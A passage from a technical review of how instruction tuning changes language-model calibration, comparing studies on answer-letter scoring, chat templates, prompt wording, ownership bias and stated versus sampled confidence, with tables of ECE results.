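Karmakar and Chatterjee also found a scoring problem that affects accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the five models averaged 79.6% with four of the prompts. The fifth prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy fell to 14.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The scoring program looked for the answer at the start of the reply, where the models had written words such as "Let" or "First".

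Two repairs changed how the program found the answer but left the reasoning unchanged. Searching the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is" brought average accuracy back to 75.5%. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of the reasoning and allowing the model to write only A, B, C or D brought it to 80.8%. The text search did worst on Qwen2.5 7B, which sometimes repeated a letter over and over, and the program mistook an early repetition for the answer.

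Such a mistake would also ruin a calibration test. If a model is right 80% of the time at an average confidence of 0.85, it is overconfident by 0.05. If the scoring program marks only 14% of its answers correct, the model appears overconfident by 0.71. An unusually high ECE with below-chance accuracy is a reason to check the scoring before drawing conclusions about the model.

### When the first token is not the answer

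Normalising has a weakness too, because it hides how often the model begins its reply with an answer letter. Suppose a tuned model usually begins with "The" or "Sure" and gives all the letters together a probability of 0.05, of which A has 0.045. The normalised confidence in A is 0.90, but it covers only the 5% of replies that begin with one of the letters. Some of that 0.045 may not refer to option A at all, since "A" can also begin a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C".

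In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) counted how often the most likely first token was a valid answer letter in tuned models, which their tables call "base LLMs". They counted again after starting the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The calibration error in the table is a variant of ECE that adapts its bins to the data. All figures are for MMLU.

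| Tuned model | Starts with a letter | Starts with a letter, reply begun | Calibration error | Calibration error, reply begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 0.206 | 0.129 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 0.246 | 0.213 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 0.187 | 0.167 |

Starting the reply lowered the calibration error of all four models. Llama's error fell by 0.077, while its measured accuracy rose from 63.1% to 68.4%. Much of the drop in error may come from reading the model's answer correctly more often. For an overconfident model, a 5.3-point rise in accuracy lowers the error by about 0.053 even if confidence stays the same.

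Most of the error remained in every model, however. Qwen2 7B had the highest error of the four even though it already started with a letter on 85.9% of questions, so failing to reply with a letter cannot be the main cause of its error. Mistral Nemo and Phi-4 still often began with something else, so their remaining errors are harder to interpret.

The result for Llama 3.1 8B also differs from the one in *Mind the Gap*. Both studies supplied the opening words of the tuned model's reply, and its accuracy was almost the same (68.4% and 68.7%), but its calibration error was 0.129 in one and 0.038 in the other. Differences in the opening words, the rest of the prompt or the error metrics could be responsible.

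The letter with the highest probability may also differ from the answer the model then writes. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six tuned models MMLU questions and told them to give only a single letter. They let each model write its full reply and used a trained classifier to identify which option the reply chose.

| Tuned model | First token and written answer differ | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
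|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

For the smallest Llama model, the most probable letter differed from the written response on more than half the questions. Some of these mismatches were refusals. The model refused to answer any of the questions in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, but the first-token method still recorded a letter.

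Wang and colleagues did not measure calibration, but their accuracy figures indicate roughly how large the effect could be. If the confidence in the letters also applied to the written answers, first-token scoring would overstate the smallest model's overconfidence by 0.061, and that of the Mistral and Mixtral models by less than 0.01. These figures are a rough upper limit on what the accuracy difference can explain. They don't show whether a letter's probability is a good measure of confidence in an answer the model never gives.

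Examples can also distort the first token. In a separate test with opinion-survey questions, Wang and colleagues added a dummy question with the choices "Option 1" to "Option 3", followed by "Answer: C". The first-token method then recorded C for Llama-2-Chat 70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt contained only an instruction to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly. Solved exam questions usually have varied answers, so they should bias the model less towards one letter.

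A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that tuned models' written answers also changed less than their first-token answers when the researchers altered the prompt. The two were about equally stable only for a Mistral model, whose letters and written answers agreed. For such a model, a calibration test based on letters at least concerns the answers that users see, whereas for Llama-2-Chat 7B it mostly does not.

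### Two results for the same models on MMLU-Pro

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested the tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, as did Hu and colleagues. Karmakar and Chatterjee used normalised probabilities, and their figures below are averages over three prompts without solved examples. Hu and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt and do not specify whether they normalised the probabilities.

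| Tuned model | Study | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Karmakar and Chatterjee | 15.7% | 0.497 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Hu and colleagues | 29.8% | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Karmakar and Chatterjee | 25.9% | 0.315 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hu and colleagues | 43.1% | 0.451 |

The models were far less accurate in the audit, but their ECE was also lower, so they must have been much less confident. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. This gives about 0.65 for Gemma in the audit and 0.94 in the other study, and about 0.57 and 0.88 for Qwen.

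Normalising cannot explain this difference. Normalising never lowers a probability, but the study that certainly normalised has the lower confidence. If Hu and colleagues used raw probabilities, normalising them would widen the gap. The remaining possible causes are the solved examples, the wording and the choice of questions, which all differ between the two studies.

An ECE that changes by about 0.14 between two reasonable set-ups is a poor basis for estimating precisely how much calibration a model lost. But both studies find both models severely overconfident, and even the lower ECEs of 0.497 and 0.315 are several times those of the base models that Hu and colleagues tested.

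### What the scoring rule can explain

Raw confidence is never higher than normalised confidence, so raw scoring can hide overconfidence but not create it. If a tuned model's average raw confidence is above its accuracy, normalising will leave the gap unchanged or widen it. Raw scoring therefore did not cause the overconfidence that He and colleagues found in Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat.

However, raw scoring can make a base model look badly calibrated when it is not. A lower ECE after post-training is therefore weak evidence of improved calibration if it comes from a zero-shot test with raw probabilities. This applies to the voice-command study by Ganesh and colleagues, which found lower ECE in three of its eight pairs.

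The objection applies much less to the large losses in calibration that Hu and colleagues reported on MMLU-Pro. Their base models had an ECE of at most 0.07 on that test, so a tendency not to reply with a letter cannot have distorted those scores much. The same is true of the GPT-4 base model, whose ECE was 0.007. In both studies, the tuned models' high ECE is the result that needs explaining.

Normalising could exaggerate that ECE if a tuned model seldom begins its reply with a letter, because the confidence then comes from a small, unrepresentative share of its replies. Researchers can check for this by reporting the total probability of the letters alongside the ECE. If that total is close to 1, the two scoring rules agree, and any remaining overconfidence must come from something else, such as the model or the prompt.

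## Prompt wording and the chat template

Developers post-train models mostly on conversations in a chat template, so a tuned model might be miscalibrated on plain-text exam questions but well calibrated in conversation. But if post-training teaches a model to answer confidently in the assistant's role, the model might instead be overconfident only when the template puts it in that role.

### The same questions with and without the template

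In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested both ideas on six pairs of base and tuned models. They gave each base model MMLU questions in plain text, and gave each tuned model the questions once in plain text and once in its chat template. They took confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters and put no solved examples in the prompt. The table shows ECE, and its last column is calculated from the other three.

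| Model | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, template | Template's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 16% |

On average, tuning raised ECE by 0.131 and the template raised it by another 0.027. All six tuned models were worse calibrated than their base models in plain text, and worse still in the template. On this test, the tuned models were overconfident in both formats.

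The template accounts for about half of the rise in both Llama 3.1 models, mainly because tuning had done them little harm in plain text. In absolute terms, the template added between 0.002 and 0.049. The highest figure, for Llama 3.1 8B, exceeds the entire 0.033 loss that *Mind the Gap* found for that model when only the tuned version had a template. The template alone could therefore explain a small loss in such a comparison, but not the losses of Qwen3 4B and the Gemma models.

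The tuned models seem to have handled plain text fairly well, since their accuracy was only 1.1 percentage points lower without the template. The template may matter more on other tasks. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that, in a test of résumé screening, the template raised a "validity" score from 0.622 to 0.781 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.287 to 0.576 for Gemma 2 2B.

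The MMLU sample was probably small. Of the 18 accuracies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report, 15 match a whole number of correct answers out of 285, which would be five questions for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model could show an ECE of around 0.05, so the base models may be better calibrated than they look. The paper also describes an all-option ECE, but some of its values look more like top-answer ECE. These problems affect the comparison between formats less, because the questions and the metric stayed the same. If each model's ECE were equally likely to rise or fall with the template, all six would rise only one time in 64.

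The template's effect is less consistent when confidence is measured with P(True) than when it is read from the answer letters. In P(True), the prompt contains a proposed answer and asks whether it is correct, and the probability of the token "true" is the confidence. With this method, the template lowered ECE in three of the six tuned models (from 0.280 to 0.233 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.227 to 0.214 in Qwen3 4B and from 0.234 to 0.194 in Qwen3 30B) and raised it in the other three. Every tuned model was still worse calibrated than its base model with or without the template, and also when it stated its confidence.

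### An earlier test in both formats

In 2023, He and colleagues ran their main experiments on the tuned models Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat in plain text and found them overconfident. They reported a conversational version of the MMLU test in an appendix. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that all earlier work had tested tuned models only in the chat format.

With five solved examples in the prompt, the tuned models had about the same accuracy and ECE in the conversational format as in plain text. Without examples, the conversational format had a larger effect. The models were then underconfident when the options had plain labels like "A" and overconfident when the labels were in brackets.

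In the conversational format, unlike in plain text, solved examples improved calibration in both cases. But they only brought it level with the plain-text results, and the models remained overconfident. He et al. conclude that the miscalibration came from tuning, which had distorted the underlying probabilities, and not from the format.

Because He and colleagues measured raw letter probabilities, the underconfidence with plain "A" labels probably reflects the low probability of a conversational reply beginning with a bare letter.

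Both studies found that overconfidence does not require the chat template. They disagree about whether the template adds to it, but they tested different models, and He and colleagues found no added error only when the prompt included solved examples, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not use.

### Wording that changes along with the template

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not run the base models in a template, so the extra 0.027 might not be specific to tuned models. They also introduced a multiple-choice question "with answer" in the plain prompt but instructed the model to answer the question in the template version. The 0.027 therefore combines the effects of the template and the new wording.

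Wording alone can have a much larger effect, as Kim and Kang (2026) found in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* with five tuned models and four question sets. They kept the models' existing answers fixed, so accuracy could not change, and varied only the text that preceded them. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that long answers were not penalised.

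Average confidence was 0.149 when the prompt contained only the question and "Answer:". It was 0.732 with the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the same models giving the same answers were underconfident in 18 with the first prompt and overconfident in all 20 with the second.

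Kim and Kang then changed one part of the prompt at a time, always within each model's template. Moving "Answer:" from the user's turn to the assistant's changed ECE by 0.031 on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only a short guess changed it by 0.175.

The instruction probably matters so much because it tells the model what form of answer to give, which is the same format problem as with answer letters. The effect should be smaller on a lettered exam where the prompt ends in "Answer:", so 0.175 is not an estimate of how much the new instruction changed the MMLU results. But it shows that a change of 0.027 is well within what wording can produce.

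Besides changing the general level of confidence, the instruction raised the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt. Applying a single temperature to all the scores could not produce this increase. Someone who tested only the bare question would conclude that these models' token probabilities contain almost no information about which answers are right.

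The effect was weaker in the base versions of the five models. The change in ECE was clearly different from zero in 11 of the 20 combinations, compared with 19 for the tuned models. Measuring calibration with a single prompt may therefore be less reliable for tuned models than for base models.

### The same answer in the assistant's or the user's turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the chat template harms calibration through "ownership bias", their term for a model being more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. To test this, they showed tuned models an MMLU question with one of its four options as the answer, placed either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message. They then asked the models how likely the answer was to be correct, and repeated this for all four options.

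They measured confidence with P(True), with a percentage, and with a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They also ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and on three sets of open-ended questions. The table shows how much higher confidence was when the answer was in the assistant's turn. All figures except those for GPT-5.2 are averages over the six open models.

| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
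|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, four options | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.268 |
| MMLU, four options, GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.222 |
| GSM8K, open-ended | 0.195 | 0.101 | 0.135 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| MMLU, open-ended | 0.075 | 0.165 | 0.196 |

A tendency to agree with the user would have pushed confidence the other way. Calibration was also worse when the answer was in the assistant's turn. For GPT-5.2, ECE was higher by 0.077 with P(True), 0.087 with percentages and 0.113 with phrases. The remedy that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose is to take a model's answer, move it into a user message and only then ask for confidence. With P(True), this had the following effect on ECE in the open models:

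| Model | Base | Tuned, answer in assistant's turn | Tuned, answer in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.233 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.214 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.149 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.655 | 0.403 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.192 |

Moving the answer closed about half of the average calibration gap between tuned and base models. Both Llama models became slightly better calibrated than their base versions, but Gemma 3 4B remained far worse than its own.

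These two versions also differ in wording. For percentages and phrases, the question refers to "your answer" when the answer is in the assistant's turn and "the answer" when it is in the user's. Other studies disagree on whether such a label matters. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models all became more likely to change their answer, by an average of 7.1 percentage points, when told that a counterargument came from their own earlier output. But in *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that simply stating who wrote the work made little difference, although models were much more lenient towards work in their own turn, especially work they had really produced.

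Ownership bias also does not explain the first experiment, in which the template raised the ECE of letter probabilities. The researcher reads those probabilities before the model has given any answer, so no earlier answer of its own can bias them.

### Answers the model did not choose

A more serious objection is that the experimenters supplied the answers attributed to the model. On MMLU they inserted all four options, so the model would not normally have given at least three of the four answers on each question.

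Inserting an answer is not a problem in itself. A language model computes its next token from the text before it, so identical text has the same effect whether the model or a researcher wrote it. Kim and Kang checked this for stated confidence by supplying a model's own answer and letting it write only the probability. Its average confidence changed by at most 0.022.

The experiment changes how often the assistant is right. In normal use, Llama 3.1 70B answers about 79% of these questions correctly, so an answer's appearance in the assistant's turn is good evidence that it is correct. When researchers insert each of the four options there once, exactly 25% of the assistant's answers are correct. A model that assigns a higher probability to an answer because it appears in the assistant's turn will look overconfident in this test, even if the increase would be justified in normal use.

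For the same reason, anything that lowers confidence across the board will tend to improve ECE here. Always reporting 0.25 would give a perfect ECE and a Brier score of

$$0.25 \times (1-0.25)^2 + 0.75 \times (0-0.25)^2 = 0.1875$$

The tuned models' average Brier scores were much better with the answer in the user's turn than in the assistant's turn. They fell from 0.297 to 0.208 for P(True), from 0.547 to 0.352 for percentages and from 0.433 to 0.181 for phrases. Even so, only the phrases did better than giving every answer a confidence of 0.25, and only slightly.

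The open-ended tests partly address this objection because they have no list of options to work through, and the model judges a single answer to each question. With P(True), ECE averaged over the six models was still higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 0.142 on GSM8K, 0.071 on TruthfulQA and 0.063 on open-ended MMLU. If these were the models' own answers, their accuracy did not justify the extra confidence.

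Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the answers self-generated, but they describe the prompts only as containing an answer "provided by the assistant or the user", so it is unclear how they obtained the answers and whether both versions used the same ones. The effect was also close to zero in some of the larger models. With P(True) on GSM8K, ECE rose by only 0.011 for Qwen3 30B and 0.004 for Gemma 3 27B.

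### Rewording the question

The wording changes so far altered the model's task or whose answer it was judging. A milder test rephrases the prompt without changing the task. The results depend heavily on how the researchers score the replies.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven tuned models the same questions using 12 prompt templates that varied the wording and answer format. When they scored Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model graded the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues did not measure calibration, but scoring errors of this size would distort it too, like those in Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit.

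Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured how steady a model's confidence is when the prompt is reworded. They tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 instruction and reasoning models, using ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For each question, they took the standard deviation of the confidence across the prompts that produced the same answer. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average of these standard deviations.

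On SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (factual questions), the scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The probability of the whole answer scored 0.94 and 0.95, so confidence typically varied by 0.05 or 0.06. That is small for a single answer, but if confidence in every answer moved in the same direction, the shift would be close to the 0.067 rise in GPT-4's ECE.

These results do not contradict Kim and Kang's. All ten of Xia and colleagues' instructions told the model to give only the answer, so they held constant the form of the reply, which Kim and Kang had varied. Xia and colleagues also excluded prompts that led to a different answer. The two studies suggest that confidence depends heavily on the expected form of the answer and little on the choice of synonyms.

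Stated confidence can be steady but poorly calibrated. On PopQA, it had a robustness score of 0.98 and an ECE of 0.61. Few studies measure calibration itself under paraphrase, but *I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on MMLU-Pro with five wordings and found broadly similar calibration across them.

None of these three studies compares tuned models with their base models. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models in *Mapping from Meaning*. They drew 12 replies to each question, either all from one wording or spread over several paraphrases, and treated more varied replies as a sign of greater uncertainty. They use "calibration" to mean how often this measure ranks a correct answer as more certain than a wrong one, so their scores are not comparable with ECE.

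| How they drew the 12 replies | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 from one wording | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| 2 from each of six wordings | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing the questions barely changed the base model's scores but closed about half of the gap between the base and chat models on both question sets. Part of the apparent loss of information after tuning therefore comes from asking each question in only one way.

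Cox and colleagues also calculated the share of variation in replies that came from differences between wordings. With two wordings and six replies to each, the share on Natural Questions was 25.5% for the base model and 32.1% for the chat model. If wording had no effect, the share would still be about 16.7%, because six replies are too few to average out chance. The chat model's share was higher in every comparison, though by only about one percentage point when they used six wordings.

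They interpret this as evidence that post-training makes a model overfit to particular wordings. Ties between questions are a simpler possible explanation. If the chat model gives the same reply 12 times to many questions, those questions all receive the same certainty, so the measure cannot rank them. New wordings break some of these ties, even if the model is no more sensitive to wording than its base version. Cox and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6, which makes identical replies more common.

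Even with six paraphrases, the chat model was still worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Temperature correction can't fix this because it doesn't change the order of the scores. The result suggests that tuning changes more than the scale of a model's confidence, but it comes from one pair of small models from 2023.

### The missing comparison

To separate the template from the training, researchers would have to run both the base and the tuned model in both formats, with the same instruction and the same solved examples. They could then calculate

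$$\bigl(\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{tuned, template}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{tuned, plain}}\bigr) - \bigl(\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{base, template}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{base, plain}}\bigr)$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, the first bracket is 0.049. If the base model's ECE rose by the same amount in the template, the difference would be zero, and the template's effect would be unrelated to post-training. If the base model's ECE did not change, post-training would have made some of the overconfidence depend on the template.

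A base model can be run with a chat template. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) repeated a comparison of Qwen2.5 base and tuned models with the chat template, although it measured agreement with a reference ranking, not calibration. A base model's training data may have included few of the template's special markers, so a version of the template that uses the plain words "User" and "Assistant" would be a useful check.

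The experiment would also need several wordings of each prompt, because researchers can't tell from one wording whether a difference of 0.03 is typical. To test ownership bias fairly, they would let each model answer freely, then ask the same question about that exact answer in both positions.

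## Asking for a number, or sampling answers, instead of reading letters

If post-training mainly changes how a model replies to lettered questions, the loss of calibration should be smaller when researchers measure confidence without relying on answer letters. They can ask the model to state how likely it is to be right (stated confidence), or draw many answers and count how many agree (sampled confidence).

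When tuned models state their confidence as a number, some studies find it fairly well calibrated, while others find it more than 60 percentage points above accuracy. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which answers the models had to judge and how hard the questions were.

### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) first compared Llama-2-70B with its chat version and found that RLHF generally made the model's own probabilities less well calibrated, as OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. They then tested whether five tuned models were better calibrated when they stated their confidence as a number, using TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

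In their simplest prompt, Tian and colleagues asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. For comparison, they also drew ten replies to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the confidence. The table shows ECE for both methods.

| Tuned model | TriviaQA, ten replies | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, ten replies | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, ten replies | TruthfulQA, stated |
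|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Another prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, because people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. This helped most on SciQ, where GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.201 to 0.056.

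The paper calls the figure from ten replies the model's conditional probability, but it is a form of sampled confidence. The experiment therefore compares two alternatives to letter probabilities with each other. The researchers also sampled the Claude models differently, keeping a default setting that discards unlikely tokens. This makes replies agree more often and probably inflates sampled confidence.

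Small changes to the prompt could cancel the advantage. When GPT-3.5 gave its guess first and its probability in a second turn, its ECE on SciQ was 0.340, higher than the 0.256 from sampling.

Llama-2-70B-Chat had lower ECE with stated confidence on all three question sets, but the other metrics were less favourable. On TriviaQA, its Brier score after temperature correction worsened from 0.156 to 0.186. The stated numbers were closer to accuracy on average but seem to have been less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

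Tian and colleagues found a better way to get a probability out of several tuned models. But they did not ask any base model to state its confidence, so their experiment cannot show whether tuning improved or worsened stated confidence.

### Forecasts from census records

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, made that comparison with eight pairs of base and tuned models. Each model received ten facts about a respondent to a 2018 US census survey, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

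Nobody can be sure of the answer from these facts, so even the best possible forecaster must often give a moderate probability. On an exam, by contrast, near-certainty is justified if the model is nearly always right.

Cruz and colleagues asked for the estimate both as a lettered choice and as a number. For the lettered choice, they used the normalised probabilities of A and B, averaged over both orders of the options. For the number, they asked for a probability between 0 and 1, started the reply with "0." and took the most likely digits. The ECE compares these forecasts with the share of people who had high incomes, across 160,000 respondents.

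When forecasts were read from the answer letters, the base models were underconfident. Their forecasts clustered around 0.5, while the tuned models' forecasts were often close to 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B's average confidence was 0.07 below its accuracy before tuning and 0.22 above it afterwards. Both versions ranked high earners above low earners equally well, so tuning made the forecasts more extreme without making them more informative.

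With numbers, the pattern reversed. The base models were now more overconfident, and the average confidence of the tuned models was roughly right. The ECE results are less clear-cut:

| Model | Letters, base | Letters, tuned | Number, base | Number, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
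| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Tuning raised ECE in six of the eight pairs with letters and in four of the eight with numbers. Cruz and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning "improves calibration of verbalized numeric answers", which is too strong for an even split. The income results do support the claim that tuned models are usually better calibrated with numbers than with letters. That was true of seven of these eight, and of GPT-4o mini, whose ECE fell from 0.24 with letters to 0.05 with numbers.

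Their four other census tasks give the broader conclusion more support:

| Task | Pairs worse after tuning, letters | Pairs worse after tuning, number |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Employed | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 (1 tie) |
| Moved house in the last year | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Public health insurance | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 (1 tie) |
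| All tasks | 29 of 40 | 13 of 40 (2 ties) |

The same eight pairs appear in every task, so the 40 results are not independent. Yi 34B accounts for four of the 13 cases in which tuning made the numeric forecasts worse.

Some of the improvement also appears because some base models could hardly do the numeric task. On commuting times, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B had an ECE of 0.44 and ranked people no better than chance. When 44% of people have long commutes, a model would get the same result by giving everyone a probability near zero. A chat-style question can put a base model at a disadvantage, just as raw letter scoring can.

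A low ECE does not guarantee a useful forecast either. The tuned Gemma 2B had a numeric ECE of only 0.02 when predicting who had moved house, but it too ranked people no better than chance. Tuning Llama 3 8B worsened its numeric ECE on income from 0.14 to 0.23 but improved its ranking, raising the chance that a high earner received a higher forecast than a low earner from 0.63 to 0.81.

### Stated confidence in every option

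Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning made stated confidence less calibrated in all six of their model pairs. As in the ownership experiment, they asked about each of the four options of every MMLU question in turn. The table shows ECE for confidence stated as percentages and as phrases, with the tuned models in their chat templates.

| Model | Percentage, base | Percentage, tuned | Phrase, base | Phrase, tuned |
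|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.348 | 0.513 | 0.316 | 0.441 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.173 | 0.414 | 0.275 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.454 | 0.654 | 0.412 | 0.545 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.404 | 0.676 | 0.359 | 0.567 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.456 | 0.713 | 0.345 | 0.548 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.521 | 0.677 | 0.336 | 0.456 |

The tuned models were also worse in plain text, so the template is not the cause.

Only one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. The tuned models' confidences added up to between about 198% and 315% on average, depending on how the researchers asked. At 315%, the average confidence in an option is 79%, but only 25% of the options are correct, so the average excess is 54 percentage points.

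A model can fail this test badly and still be well calibrated about the answers it gives. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, states 0.85 for its own answer and states 0.50 for each of the other three options. Its top-answer ECE is 0.05. Each of the other options is correct in about 6.7% of cases, so over all four options the ECE is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,|0.85-0.80| + \tfrac{3}{4}\,|0.50-0.067| \approx 0.34$$

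This model is slightly overconfident about its own answers, but when it checks other people's answers, it accepts wrong ones far too often. A result for one use does not carry over to the other.

### Hard questions and missing numbers

Karmakar and Chatterjee asked tuned models only about the answer each model had chosen, so asking about every option cannot explain their audit's findings. These are the results on MMLU-Pro. The average stated confidence is calculated by adding the reported excess to the accuracy.

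| Tuned model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE, letters | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | about 94% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.9% | about 93% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | about 90% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | about 83% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | about 98% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and was worse calibrated than normalised letter probabilities in all five models. Llama 3.2 3B's letter probabilities were fairly well calibrated, but its stated confidence averaged about 83% when its accuracy was 23%.

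On the audit's four easier tasks, stated confidence sometimes had the higher ECE and sometimes the lower, with differences ranging from about −0.32 to +0.30. The failure on MMLU-Pro is therefore a poor guide to how these models behave on questions they can usually answer.

Some models also failed to state a number. With one of the five prompts, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of film reviews and 42% of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 99% and 95% with another prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded every combination of model, task and prompt in which fewer than 80% of replies contained a readable number. This precaution is sensible because a model may give a number more often on some kinds of question than on others. A study that drops unreadable replies without saying so could therefore be reporting calibration on an unrepresentative sample.

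The request for a confidence gave 0.8 as an example, which may have drawn some replies towards high numbers. But the overconfidence persisted when the researchers asked for a percentage instead. The amount by which stated confidence exceeded accuracy changed by less than 0.10 in four of the five models. For Llama 3.2 3B it fell from 0.60 to 0.32, though only one prompt produced enough readable replies to calculate the second figure.

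The main analysis covers only tuned models, so it does not show how much tuning contributed to this overconfidence. A base model might have been just as overconfident in the numbers it stated.

### One stated confidence for every exam

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, measured two kinds of confidence on the same three pairs, using MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Easy (grade-school science questions). For each question, they showed the model the option it had given the highest likelihood, labeled as the selected answer, and asked for the probability that it was correct. They restricted the reply to a number, so every reply was readable.

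They also calculated the entropy of the probabilities over the *M* options, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}$$

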